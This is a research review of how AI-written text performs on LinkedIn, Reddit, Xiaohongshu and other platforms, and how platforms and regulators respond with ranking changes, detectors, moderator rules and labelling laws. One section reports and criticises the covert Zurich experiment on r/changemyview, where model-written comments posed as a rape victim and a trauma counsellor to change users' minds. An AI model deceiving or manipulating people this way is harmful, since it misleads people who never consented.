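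The number *a* measures whether a person's posts do better when they contain more AI writing, and *b* measures the difference between people who use a lot of AI and people who use little. The estimate of *a* was 0.152 on a log scale, so a post whose AI-writing score was 0.1 above its author's average drew about 1.5% more engagement (*e*^0.0152 ≈ 1.015). It also drew 1.9% more comments.

These differences are small. For a post with the median total of 76 reactions and comments, 1.5% is about one extra reaction or comment. Even a post that scored 0.3 above its author's average, more than twice the scores' standard deviation of 0.13, would draw only about 5% more engagement. Length and links mattered much more. A post twice as long as the author's others drew 24% more engagement, and one with a link drew 17% less.

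### Length and links

For each 0.1 increase in the AI score, an author's posts were also 3.0% longer, 11.9% less likely to contain a link, 5.0% more likely to ask readers to follow the author and 3.1% more likely to ask for comments. Wu and colleagues estimated how much of AI's advantage came from ten such features, which also included emoji, hashtags, bulleted lines and how positive the post sounded.

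Each feature's contribution is the product of two numbers. Going from an AI score of 0 to 1 raised the logarithm of a post's word count by 0.291 (about a third more words), and each increase of 1 in that logarithm went with 0.31 more in the logarithm of engagement. Length therefore accounts for 0.291 × 0.31, or about 0.09, of the total of 0.152, which is 60%. The absence of links accounts for another 34%, and requests for engagement for about 5%. All ten features together account for 92.4%, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. In another model that also adjusted for topic, the estimate of *a* fell to 0.005. For comments, the ten features account for 72.4%, and a small advantage remained.

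Readers therefore seem not to have cared about the AI wording itself. When someone wrote two posts of the same length, with the same requests and no links, the one with more AI writing did about as well as the other.

Whether AI caused the extra engagement depends on why the AI posts were longer. If a chatbot expands a 100-word draft to 130 words and the longer version gets more responses, AI caused the increase, and adjusting for length hides a real effect. But people may use a chatbot mainly when they have something substantial to announce, such as a finished project, and those posts would have been long and popular anyway. Links raise a similar problem. Someone who shares an article with one line of comment has little reason to use a chatbot, so posts with links may be a different kind of post. The adjustment is calculated the same way in both cases, so it can't show which explanation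 is right.

Some of the pattern could also come from the detector, EditLens, which may give higher scores to long posts without links even when a person wrote every word. If the team's LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT come with reaction counts, running the same regression on them would help test this. If old posts with high scores also did better than their authors' other posts, then LinkedIn users reward a style that resembles AI writing, and the pattern has little to do with chatbots.

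### Heavy users and light users

The comparison between people gave a different result. An author whose average score was 0.1 higher than another's received about 3.5% fewer reactions per post but about 13% more comments. Whether AI appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether success is measured by comments or reactions.

Part of the reason may be that heavy users ask for comments more often. Among authors with at least two posts, the table compares the top fifth by average score with the bottom fifth.

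| | Most AI | Least AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in nine months | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Words per post | 173 | 144 |
| Posts with a link | 12.3% | 33.2% |
| Posts asking for comments | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Posts asking readers to share | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Posts about politics | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Posts about work and employment | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Posts about science and technology | 16.6% | 13.1% |

One post in the data promises to send something to everyone who comments "TRUST", so the comments on it are closer to requests than to discussion. But even heavy users asked for comments in only 3.4% of their posts, so most of the difference must have other causes. For example, heavy users may trade comments with each other or attract more automated ones.

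The difference in politics matters more for public discussion. On LinkedIn, AI writing seems to be concentrated in posts about careers and technology, where readers lose little if the opinions are generic. However, careful business prose may also resemble a chatbot's writing more than an angry election post does, and the detector would then exaggerate the difference.

Language could also distort the scores. Authors in Brazil had the highest average, 0.589, compared with 0.492 in the United States. But only 6% of the Brazilians' posts were in English, and those who posted in English averaged 0.483 on those posts, slightly below the Americans, so EditLens may give Portuguese higher scores. That can't explain the averages for Pakistan (0.519) and India (0.513), where nearly all posts were in English. Some of those authors may be using AI to write in a second language, which is the use that defenders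 of AI writing have in mind.

### Authors whose AI use changed

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 people who had at least four posts. They split the time between each person's first and last post in half, then compared people whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 from the first half to the second with people whose score fell by at least 0.1 or barely changed.

| Change from first half to second | Score rose | Barely changed | Score fell |
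|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6,616 | 9,460 | 6,314 |
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |

The researchers conclude that people who increase their AI use get more engagement and become more productive. The engagement figures fit this conclusion better than the posting figures do, because people whose AI use fell also posted more often than before. People whose use rose had an advantage of only about 6% over them in posting.

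Many of these people may not have changed their habits. The median author had seven posts, so each half contains three or four. If one person's posts vary in score as much as LinkedIn posts in general do, chance alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the actual figure was 0.105. The changes in the two groups were also nearly equal and opposite, with average scores rising from 0.412 to 0.579 in one and falling from 0.580 to 0.414 in the other. One person's posts probably vary less than LinkedIn posts in general, so some of the changes are likely to be real. But much of this analysis may just repeat the first one, by finding that people's longer, higher-scoring posts did better regardless of when they wrote them.

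The gain for people whose scores rose also depends on who is in the sample. When the researchers included people with only two or three posts, the advantage over people whose scores barely changed shrank from 3.7% to 0.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss for people whose scores fell was more consistent, at 8% to 10% in every version of the analysis.

The researchers acknowledge that these findings don't prove AI causes engagement. For example, someone who starts looking for a job may post more, write longer posts, reply to every comment and begin using a chatbot in the same month.

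Even without proof of cause, an author who wants attention has a reason to use AI, because a chatbot saves time, readers seldom recognise its text, and the posts do at least as well as before. The author also has a reason not to mention it, since TikTok posts got fewer likes after their creators had to admit using AI. Authors on Medium seem to have behaved accordingly. Sun and colleagues searched for the disclosures that the site requires and found that only 0.81% of authors had complied.

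A change that benefits one author may not benefit LinkedIn's users as a whole. A feed has limited room, so when one post moves up, another moves down. If everyone's posts become a third longer, the extra length helps nobody stand out, and everyone has more to scroll through. Comparing each author's posts only with that author's other posts can't detect this effect.

### Reddit

AI text should be less attractive on Reddit than on LinkedIn, because people post under pseudonyms, seldom build a career on their posts, and can vote a comment down. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 of Reddit's largest communities (subreddits) from January 2022 to December 2024. They used a detector based on how predictable a text is, and counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. They excluded everything under 250 tokens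 (very roughly 190 words), which reduced the sample from 38 million comments to 9 million.

With these strict rules, they found little AI text. The highest monthly share was 8.5%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The men's fashion community r/malefashionadvice reached 7.7% and r/askscience 6.3%, both in July 2023. Debate communities had the lowest shares, with a peak of 1.3% in r/politics, and r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth also had very little AI text. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who come to argue want to express their own views. Opening posts were a partial exception, with AI text reaching 3.5% of those in the debating community r/changemyview in the third quarter of 2024.

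The true shares are probably higher. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate, and the data end almost two years ago.

About 2% of active users produced all the AI text. That figure is low largely because few comments were AI-generated, so few people can have written them, and it is weak evidence that a small group is flooding the site. The detector flagged between 10% and 40% of these users' comments, which the researchers take as a sign that people who adopt AI keep relying on it. That is possible, but a single mistake by the detector would also give someone with five long comments a share of 20%.

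To measure engagement, the researchers compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of AI and human comments for each month in which a subreddit had at least 50 of each, which gave 102 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each as large as the set of AI comments, and tested whether the scores differed. They counted a difference as real if more than half of the samples gave a significant result.

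There was no such difference in 76 of the 102 comparisons. AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, and lower only in r/worldnews in June 2023. Chance can't explain a split of 25 to 1, but these results come from only a few communities. The researchers' breakdown covers 24 of the 26 differences, and 17 of those are from r/relationship_advice and r/teenagers.

The r/teenagers results are doubtful. They run from April 2022 to May 2023, so some predate ChatGPT. When the researchers read the early comments that the detector had flagged, they found repetitive text without punctuation, and they suspected that people had used cruder tools to write it. Teenagers could also have typed it themselves. A detector that looks for predictable words will flag a comment that repeats the same joke many times, because after the first few repetitions every word is easy to predict. If other members upvoted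 the joke, those upvotes would count in favor of AI-written text.

The r/relationship_advice results are more interesting, because there were ten of them, between December 2022 and November 2024, and a chatbot is well suited to giving advice. The average effect was a Cliff's delta of 0.28. This measure compares every AI comment with every human one, and equals the share of pairs in which the AI comment scored higher minus the share in which the human comment did. If no scores were tied, 0.28 would mean that the AI comment scored higher in 64 of every 100 pairs.

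This probably overstates the advantage. With only 50 comments of each kind, a delta below about 0.23 wouldn't be statistically significant, so the comparisons that pass the test tend to be those where chance enlarged the difference. The researchers also calculated delta only from the samples that gave a significant result. Because the samples were small, the test could have missed modest differences in either direction, so the 76 comparisons without a clear difference are weak evidence that AI and human comments do equally well.

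Like the posts on LinkedIn, the AI comments were longer. In the debating communities they averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for human comments. La Cava and colleagues matched comments by subreddit and month but not by length, topic, author or how soon they appeared in a thread. Early comments tend to collect more votes, and someone using a chatbot can post a long comment sooner than someone typing one.

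Opening posts did less well. In the 14 comparisons with a significant difference, AI posts scored lower in eight and higher in six. They scored lower in r/CryptoCurrency, r/writing and r/changemyview, and higher in r/AITAH, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and r/offmychest, where they confess things. La Cava and colleagues think readers may scrutinise opening posts more closely than comments, but the eight-to-six split is too close to strongly support that explanation. Oddly, AI text did best where people expect true personal stories, so readers there evidently couldn't tell or didn't mind.

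### Tone

La Cava and colleagues also used a program that scores comments for social signals. AI comments contained more praise and appreciation than human ones in most kinds of community, and more emotional support in advice and question-and-answer communities. Human comments contained more expressions of similarity in every kind of community, as when someone answers a question about divorce by describing their own, though the program may have missed small differences. In the debating communities, human comments also contained more conflict and, unusually, more support, since people back up those who agree with them.

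Less conflict can make a debate worse, because debate needs disagreement. A newcomer who asks whether to leave a job also learns more from three people who left theirs than from warm, general advice.

LinkedIn did not fit this pattern. Posts with more AI writing were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts. LinkedIn posts are usually so cheerful already that using a chatbot may not make them more so.

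### Xiaohongshu

Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, is a Chinese platform where people share advice and experiences on subjects such as travel, fashion and relationships. In *RedNote-Vibe*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 148,000 posts from October 2020 to July 2025 and ran their own detector on the roughly 90,000 published since language models became widely available. The posts it classified as human had higher median engagement in all six subject areas compared, especially travel, careers and relationships. Few very popular posts were classified as AI-generated.

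This is consistent with the LinkedIn result, though it looks like the opposite. Li and colleagues compared different people's posts, and LinkedIn's heavy AI users also received fewer reactions than other people did. The results for comments are similar on the two platforms too. On Xiaohongshu, the gap between AI and human posts was smaller for comments than for likes. Li and colleagues think this is because commenting takes more thought than liking. Requests for comments or automated replies could also narrow the gap.

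The researchers also looked at 829 authors with at least four posts each. The detector attributed none of the posts to AI for 570 of them, all for 230, and some for 29. Those 29 had the highest engagement. The researchers suggest that these authors use AI strategically and refine its output, but 29 people is a small sample from which to infer that.

The mixed group has only 29 authors, which is a reason to doubt the detector. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of posts from before ChatGPT. If such errors were random, someone who wrote four posts without AI would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag, and more than 100 of the roughly 600 such authors would end up in the mixed group by mistake. The errors probably cluster by author, with the detector clearing some people's writing every time and flagging other people's every time. Some of the 230 authors who supposedly rely on AI for everything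 may therefore just write in a style that the detector wrongly flags.

### When a platform adds a writing tool

The best evidence about cause comes from Change.org, a site where people write petitions and ask others to sign. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before people in Australia, and Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay as a natural experiment. They estimated the effect as

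(change in the three countries) − (change in Australia over the same weeks).

Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as a change to the site or people's own use of ChatGPT, cancels out. The method assumes that without the tool, petitions would have followed the same trend in every country. They did follow the same trend before the tool arrived, and adding New Zealand and India to the comparison gave consistent results.

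Access to the tool made the median petition about 55 words longer, from a base of 110, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. The average similarity in meaning between two petitions also rose by 0.055, from a base of 0.583. People who rated a sample found the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive.

But petitions written with access to the tool did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 points (95% interval 1.55 to 7.74), a substantial loss given that only about 28% of all petitions reached ten. The researchers estimate that a little over half of the petitions written with access were written using the tool. If access made no difference to the rest, the loss among those written with the tool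 could be as large as nine points.

This result should change how we read the LinkedIn study. Before the tool, longer petitions did better on Change.org, just as longer posts do on LinkedIn, but the tool made petitions longer without any benefit. Length had probably been a sign of something else, such as an organiser who cared enough to write a long petition and press friends to sign it. A chatbot can write the long petition but can't press the organiser's friends to sign. This is what we would expect from the effort argument, and Corpus and colleagues found further support for it. Ratings of a petition's writing and persuasiveness were good predictors of its success before the tool arrived, but weak or even negative predictors afterwards.

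If the same is true of LinkedIn, the 60% of AI's advantage that comes from longer posts may be mostly an illusion. The comparison is imperfect because people sign petitions partly for the cause, and many find them through a friend's message rather than a feed. The ten weeks also came early, when AI drafts were more novel.

Companies can run cleaner experiments because they control who gets a tool. CUHK Business School's *While AI whispers, content creators make magic* describes an experiment on an Asian short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. From July 2023, the platform gave randomly chosen creators AI-generated titles for their videos, many of which had no title before. With the tool, videos were 41% more likely to have a title, and they got 1.6% more views and 0.9% more watch time on average.

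A title also helps the recommendation system work out who might like a video, so the increase may not mean that viewers liked the titles. Where a person would have written a title anyway, an AI title reduced views by 37.9%. AI titles that creators had heavily edited did better than having no AI titles. These last two results are less reliable, because the platform randomised who had the tool but not who used or edited its suggestions. Still, they fit the idea that AI text is more useful when there would otherwise be no text than when it replaces what a person would have written.

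### What engagement leaves out

Even a perfect experiment on engagement would not show whether readers want AI text. In all the comparisons of posts on LinkedIn, Reddit and Xiaohongshu, the AI use was mostly undisclosed. A like on such a post is a response to the words from someone who probably assumed a person wrote them. Some readers would mind if they found out, and others would not.

Ranking also affects the number of reactions. A platform that ranks posts by how much time people spend on them will show long posts to more people, so those posts will collect more reactions. Suppose 1,000 people see a short post and 30 react, while 2,000 see a longer AI-assisted one and 40 react. The longer post gets a third more reactions, but the share of readers who react is 2% instead of 3%. Neither Wu and colleagues nor La Cava and colleagues had data on views, so their results are compatible with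 readers liking AI posts less.

Some of the responses may come from automated accounts that LinkedIn has failed to block, and automated comments can also attract real ones. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (2025), Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov studied Weibo's official CommentRobot using about 106,000 posts by 64,000 people. According to INFORMS, posts that received a comment from the bot got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, and an experiment with 348 users supported the result. Many of the people who joined in replied to each other rather than to the bot.

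Weibo also lets influencers switch on an AI agent that answers their followers' comments under a visible "AI Agent" tag. Levitt (2026), in *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*, studied 225 influencers whose agents answered about 5% of comments, and reports that followers who got such a reply commented more on the influencer's later posts. This is one of the few cases in which labelled AI text increased engagement on a real platform. But the comparison was with followers who got no reply, so AI replies may still be much worse than replies from the influencers themselves.

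Two registered trials should help with the missing views and labels. In one (August 2026, *AI in Writing*), the researcher is posting on LinkedIn and X on a random schedule. A third of the 468 planned posts use no AI, a third use it for editing, and a third are lightly changed AI drafts. Followers don't know which are which, and the main measure is engagement divided by the number of times the platform showed the post. The design avoids most of the problems with the LinkedIn study, but the trial covers only one author and is too small. The smallest change it can reliably detect is 0.8 percentage points from a typical engagement rate of 3%, or about 27%. In Wu and colleagues' data, moving from the lowest possible AI score to the highest was associated with only 16% more engagement, and the trial would probably miss an effect of that size.

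*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is an ongoing trial on a large knowledge-sharing platform. It compares labels such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" on content of equal quality, and records clicks as well as likes. The click data would provide some of the first good evidence on whether people avoid labelled AI material when they aren't paid to read it.

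## What platforms and communities have done

In 2026 LinkedIn began using its ranking system against AI text, and other sites and communities have tried detectors, rules and bans. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from company announcements and news stories about one site at a time. These don't compare the site with a similar one that took no action.

### LinkedIn

In May 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would stop recommending posts it identified as generic AI content, though the author's connections and followers would still be able to see them. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*, the company's engineers worked with its editors to separate posts that add perspective or expertise from posts that repeat existing ideas. The Next Web reported that LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy but shared no data on false positives.

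Without that data, the accuracy figure means little. If 10% of posts are slop and the system correctly classifies 94% of slop and 94% of other posts, more than a third of the posts it flags would not be slop.

LinkedIn then added the "Seems like AI slop" button on 30 July and withdrew its AI rewriting tool at the same time. It uses clicks on the button as one of several signals for its classifiers, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026). It also began privately telling authors when other members had flagged their posts as seeming AI-generated. TechSpot's *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* reports that LinkedIn intends these notices as feedback, not as an accusation of spamming. The company says it has safeguards against people using the button to target a member unfairly, according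 to Gamble's *LinkedIn Says Its “Sounds Like AI Slop” Feature Has Been Used*, but it has not publicly explained them.

Rogelberg wrote that more than a million people had used the button in the first two weeks, while CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) reported more than a million clicks. A million people would be about one in 1,300 of LinkedIn's registered users, many of whom seldom visit. If the figure counts clicks, most could have come from a much smaller group of irritated readers.

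LinkedIn's main evidence of success is that views of posts it classifies as AI slop fell by 40% within a few weeks. But LinkedIn decides both which posts count as slop and how widely to show them, so the fall is good evidence that the ranking changed. As TechSpot points out, the figure doesn't show whether people are publishing less AI-generated text.

It also doesn't show whether discussion improved. If slop used to get 1,500 of every 10,000 views and now gets 900, the other 600 may have gone to thoughtful posts, dull posts by people, or AI posts that the classifiers missed. Total views may also have fallen, since August is a holiday month for many professionals, and LinkedIn did not publish the total. The company was changing its classifiers during the same weeks, so the "before" and "after" figures may cover different sets of posts. LinkedIn could answer much of this by keeping the old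 ranking for a random group of members and comparing what they and other members read, write and say they enjoy. It may have done so privately.

GPTZero's counts suggest that the crackdown reached only part of LinkedIn's AI text. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that the share of LinkedIn posts flagged by GPTZero's extension rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. Mangla and Cui also report 42% for July to October as a whole, so the share seems hardly to have changed after the button appeared. If every AI post had lost 40% of its views, AI's share of views would have dropped from 42% to about 30%. The comparison is rough because GPTZero counts different posts and doesn't count views, but its users should still have seen fewer AI posts in that case.

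The most likely explanation is that LinkedIn's "slop" is a much narrower category than "AI-generated". *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the company disputes the detection firms' estimates. LinkedIn also does not object to all AI help. Its editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, told CNN that "not everyone is a born communicator".

The combined share of AI-generated posts on several platforms has stopped rising. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged about 10% of posts early in the year, 19% by July, and between 18% and 19% since. Hutchinson connects the levelling off with the platforms' measures. That is possible, but the early figure covers three platforms and the later ones five, and growth may also slow because most people who want a chatbot to write their posts already use one. Graphite found a similar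 plateau in new web articles, where no single company controls the ranking.

Roth also told CNN that executives often run a post through a chatbot, see it perform poorly and ask his team why. Wu and colleagues found instead that a person's posts did slightly better when they contained more AI writing. Roth hears mainly from disappointed authors, which could explain the difference. Wu and colleagues' data also end in February 2026, before LinkedIn's crackdown. AI posts may now do badly because LinkedIn shows them to fewer people, so a repeat of the study with newer data would measure LinkedIn's policy as well as readers' tastes.

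### Substack and Digg

In July 2026, the newsletter site Substack added a tool, built with Pangram, that lets readers scan a post or comment, see an estimate of how much AI went into it, and decide what to do. A reader has to be suspicious enough to run the scan, so the tool is less useful than a label for choosing what to open. It should also be less reliable for comments, because detectors make more mistakes on short texts.

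Some readers avoid posts that a detector has flagged. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who uses a detection tool on LinkedIn, told Bloomberg that it saves him time because "I definitely won't even open and read those posts". None of the label experiments measured this behaviour. But Noll chose to install a detector, so he probably dislikes AI text more than most people.

Many measures on other platforms concern pictures and video. In *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, Hutchinson (2026) lists a Pinterest setting that limits AI content, Snapchat's decision to stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, and stricter enforcement by Reddit against AI-generated spam. He expects some platform to ban AI content entirely. Meta, by contrast, is promoting AI content. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July that the company's new image and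 video generators would greatly expand what people can discover on its services.

The most dramatic case is Digg, a link-sharing site popular in the 2000s that had recently relaunched. In March 2026 it shut down its app and laid off staff. Rogelberg quotes the company as explaining that spammers noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. "Within hours", the company wrote, it faced AI agents and automated accounts on a scale it had not expected. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said it needed time to fight the bots. The site became an aggregator of AI news.

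Bots are especially dangerous to a site like Digg because members' votes decide which links others see. A new site is also more vulnerable than an old one, since it has fewer real members to outvote the fake ones and less history to help identify them. But Digg's account is a company's explanation of its own failure. Digg might have struggled to compete with Reddit even without bots, and it did not publish figures that would separate the two causes. It is also unclear how much language models contributed, because spammers were voting for their own links long before ChatGPT.

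### Moderators' rules on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteers write and enforce most of the rules in each community. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Travis Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of communities that restrict AI-generated content. The moderators worried about quality, relations between members, and whether they could govern their communities. They feared that without rules their communities would become less useful and less sociable.

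The moderators could not rely on software to find AI text, so they looked for signs such as a sudden change in someone's style. This took a lot of time, and they knew they made mistakes. They still thought that discussing the rules with members had limited the disruption. The researchers chose communities that already restricted AI, so these moderators are probably more worried about it than most.

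Rules like these were still rare when Lloyd and other colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits for *AI Rules?* (2025). But the number of subreddits with such rules more than doubled in a year. Larger communities and those about art or celebrities were more likely to have them. Many of the rules were mainly about images.

Social support communities were less likely to have a rule about AI text. This is surprising if people object most to AI text when they want to know who is speaking. These communities may not have needed rules, since La Cava and colleagues found very little AI text in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. Their moderators may also hesitate to question someone asking for help.

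Members also may not follow a rule. On Medium, fewer than 1% of authors made the disclosures the site requires. A rule that nobody can check mostly restrains people who would have been considerate anyway, although it lets moderators remove obvious cases without arguing about their quality.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

In r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes someone's mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran accounts there that posted comments written by language models, to see how often the comments would earn deltas. The community's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments.

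The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The researchers tested three approaches. In one, the model saw only the post. In another, they had trained it on comments that had earned deltas. In the third, it also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's earlier posts. In some comments, the model posed as someone else, such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

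The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community in April 2025. The moderators wrote that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI" and asked the university to prevent publication. Many members were furious, mainly about being experimented on without consent and about the invented victims. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers decided not to publish.

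Their draft reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did, and that members had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The first result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison group was whoever happened to reply, and many replies on Reddit are short or careless. The second fits the blind comparisons, in which readers were poor at recognising AI text, though some members may have had suspicions they didn't voice.

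The case resembles Pew's survey question about people who enjoy something and then learn that AI made it. The comments were good contributions by the community's own measure, but members still felt wronged when they found out. Their anger is poor evidence of how people feel about AI wording alone, since there would also have been an outcry if the researchers had typed the same false stories by hand. Nobody seems to have measured whether members posted less afterwards or accused each other more often.

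### Why people stopped asking questions

Within a week of ChatGPT's release in 2022, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by it. Its moderators said too many of the answers were wrong but looked right, so volunteers could not check them fast enough.

The number of posts on Stack Overflow fell steeply after ChatGPT's release. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese ones, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than expected from the trends on the comparison sites. Stack Overflow had been shrinking before ChatGPT, so a simple count of posts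 would have overstated ChatGPT's effect.

The switch to chatbots, which could answer people's questions faster, explains the first months of the decline far better than AI text filling the site with bad answers and driving people away. The early ban supports this explanation, and so do the votes that members give posts. Bad answers should have lowered those votes, but the researchers found no significant change. The decline was also larger for the most widely used programming languages, which chatbots know best. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) likewise found, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, that visits and questions fell most on topics where ChatGPT does well.

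Burtch and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced users cut back about equally. If the second result is right, the site lost good contributions along with repetitive beginners' questions.

Burtch and colleagues found no such decline in Reddit communities on the same kinds of subjects, and suggest that social ties kept people there. Someone who wants to talk to other programmers has more reason to prefer a person's answer than someone who only wants a working line of code. The Stack Overflow result is therefore a poor guide to how AI text will affect an ordinary feed. The decline still affects people who never use a chatbot, because they can no longer find the public answers that others would have written. The studies cover ChatGPT's first months, and researchers could not use mathematics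 forums as a comparison today because models have become so good at mathematics.

### People accused of using AI

Enforcing Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated text led to a dispute over false accusations. In May 2023 the company that runs the site told its moderators to stop suspending people in most cases of suspected AI use, partly because it believed they were punishing people who had written their own answers. Many moderators went on strike in June, arguing that the policy would let wrong answers flood the site. Negotiations ended the dispute in August. There was no way to check how many of the suspended people were innocent.

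LinkedIn's button lets a much larger group make the same judgement. If AI writes 42% of posts on LinkedIn, and members suspect posts at the same rates as the participants in Joos and colleagues' experiment, about four in ten of the posts they suspect will be human-written. Members probably click only when they feel fairly sure, which may reduce mistakes, but they may also click because they dislike the author. In *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*, 404 Media found it odd that LinkedIn did not simply ask whether AI had generated the post. The button's name combines a guess about the source with a judgement of quality, so an author who receives a notice can't tell which one readers meant.

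The best evidence on who gets accused of using AI comes from *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2025). In three online experiments, people looked at profiles of fictional freelance writers and judged whether each had used AI, how good the writing was and whether to hire the person. The researchers found only some support for the idea that people suspect certain demographic groups more than others. But whoever the freelancer was, people who suspected AI use rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire its author. Low opinions of the writing may be part of the cause of the suspicion, since readers who find a text dull may conclude that a machine wrote it.

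Writing style probably affects who gets accused of using AI at least as much as demographic group does. Jakesch and colleagues found that readers take a chatty tone and mentions of family as signs of a human author, so people who write formally and don't write about themselves should attract more suspicion. This would include many people who learned English at school or who write reports for a living. The claim that non-native speakers suffer most rests mainly on tests of older detectors, since nobody seems to have counted accusations on a social media site and broken them down by the accused person's language or background.

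How a detector's mistakes are spread also matters more than their total number. If a platform's classifier wrongly flags 2% of human posts, everyone might lose one post in 50, which few people would notice, or one person in 50 might lose nearly every post because their ordinary style resembles a chatbot's. The results from Xiaohongshu suggested that a detector's errors cluster by author. LinkedIn at least notifies such people that something is wrong, but the only remedy it offers is to write differently.

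In a similar dispute over a picture around the end of 2022, Reddit's r/Art community banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting what a moderator took to be AI art. Moran offered to send the working files, and the moderator replied that Moran should find another style even if the painting was genuine. Writers accused of using AI can sometimes show earlier drafts, but few people keep drafts of a comment.

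### Labelling laws in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, most of which applies from August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Lawmakers negotiated some extra time for systems already on the market. The requirement does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote.

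The other duty applies to organisations and professionals who use AI to write text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Seth's Blog proposed much the same test, based on who approved a text instead of who made it. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a neighbour's chatbot-written post about the bus cuts needs no label. A consultant's LinkedIn post might need one if it informed the public about a matter of public interest, unless the consultant had checked it and took responsibility for it.

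China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further. AI services must generally add a visible notice to the text they generate and must put a hidden marker in the data of the files they produce. Anyone who posts AI-generated content, professionally or not, must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden marker and label the post as AI-generated if they find one. If there is no marker but the author declares AI use, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a marker nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI.

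Copying text out of a chatbot removes the hidden marker, and the person copying it can delete the visible notice. Undeclared AI posts on Chinese platforms will therefore mostly carry the "suspected" label or none. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, viewers wanted to avoid content more when a notice said it was suspected AI and asked them to verify it than when it had a clear label.
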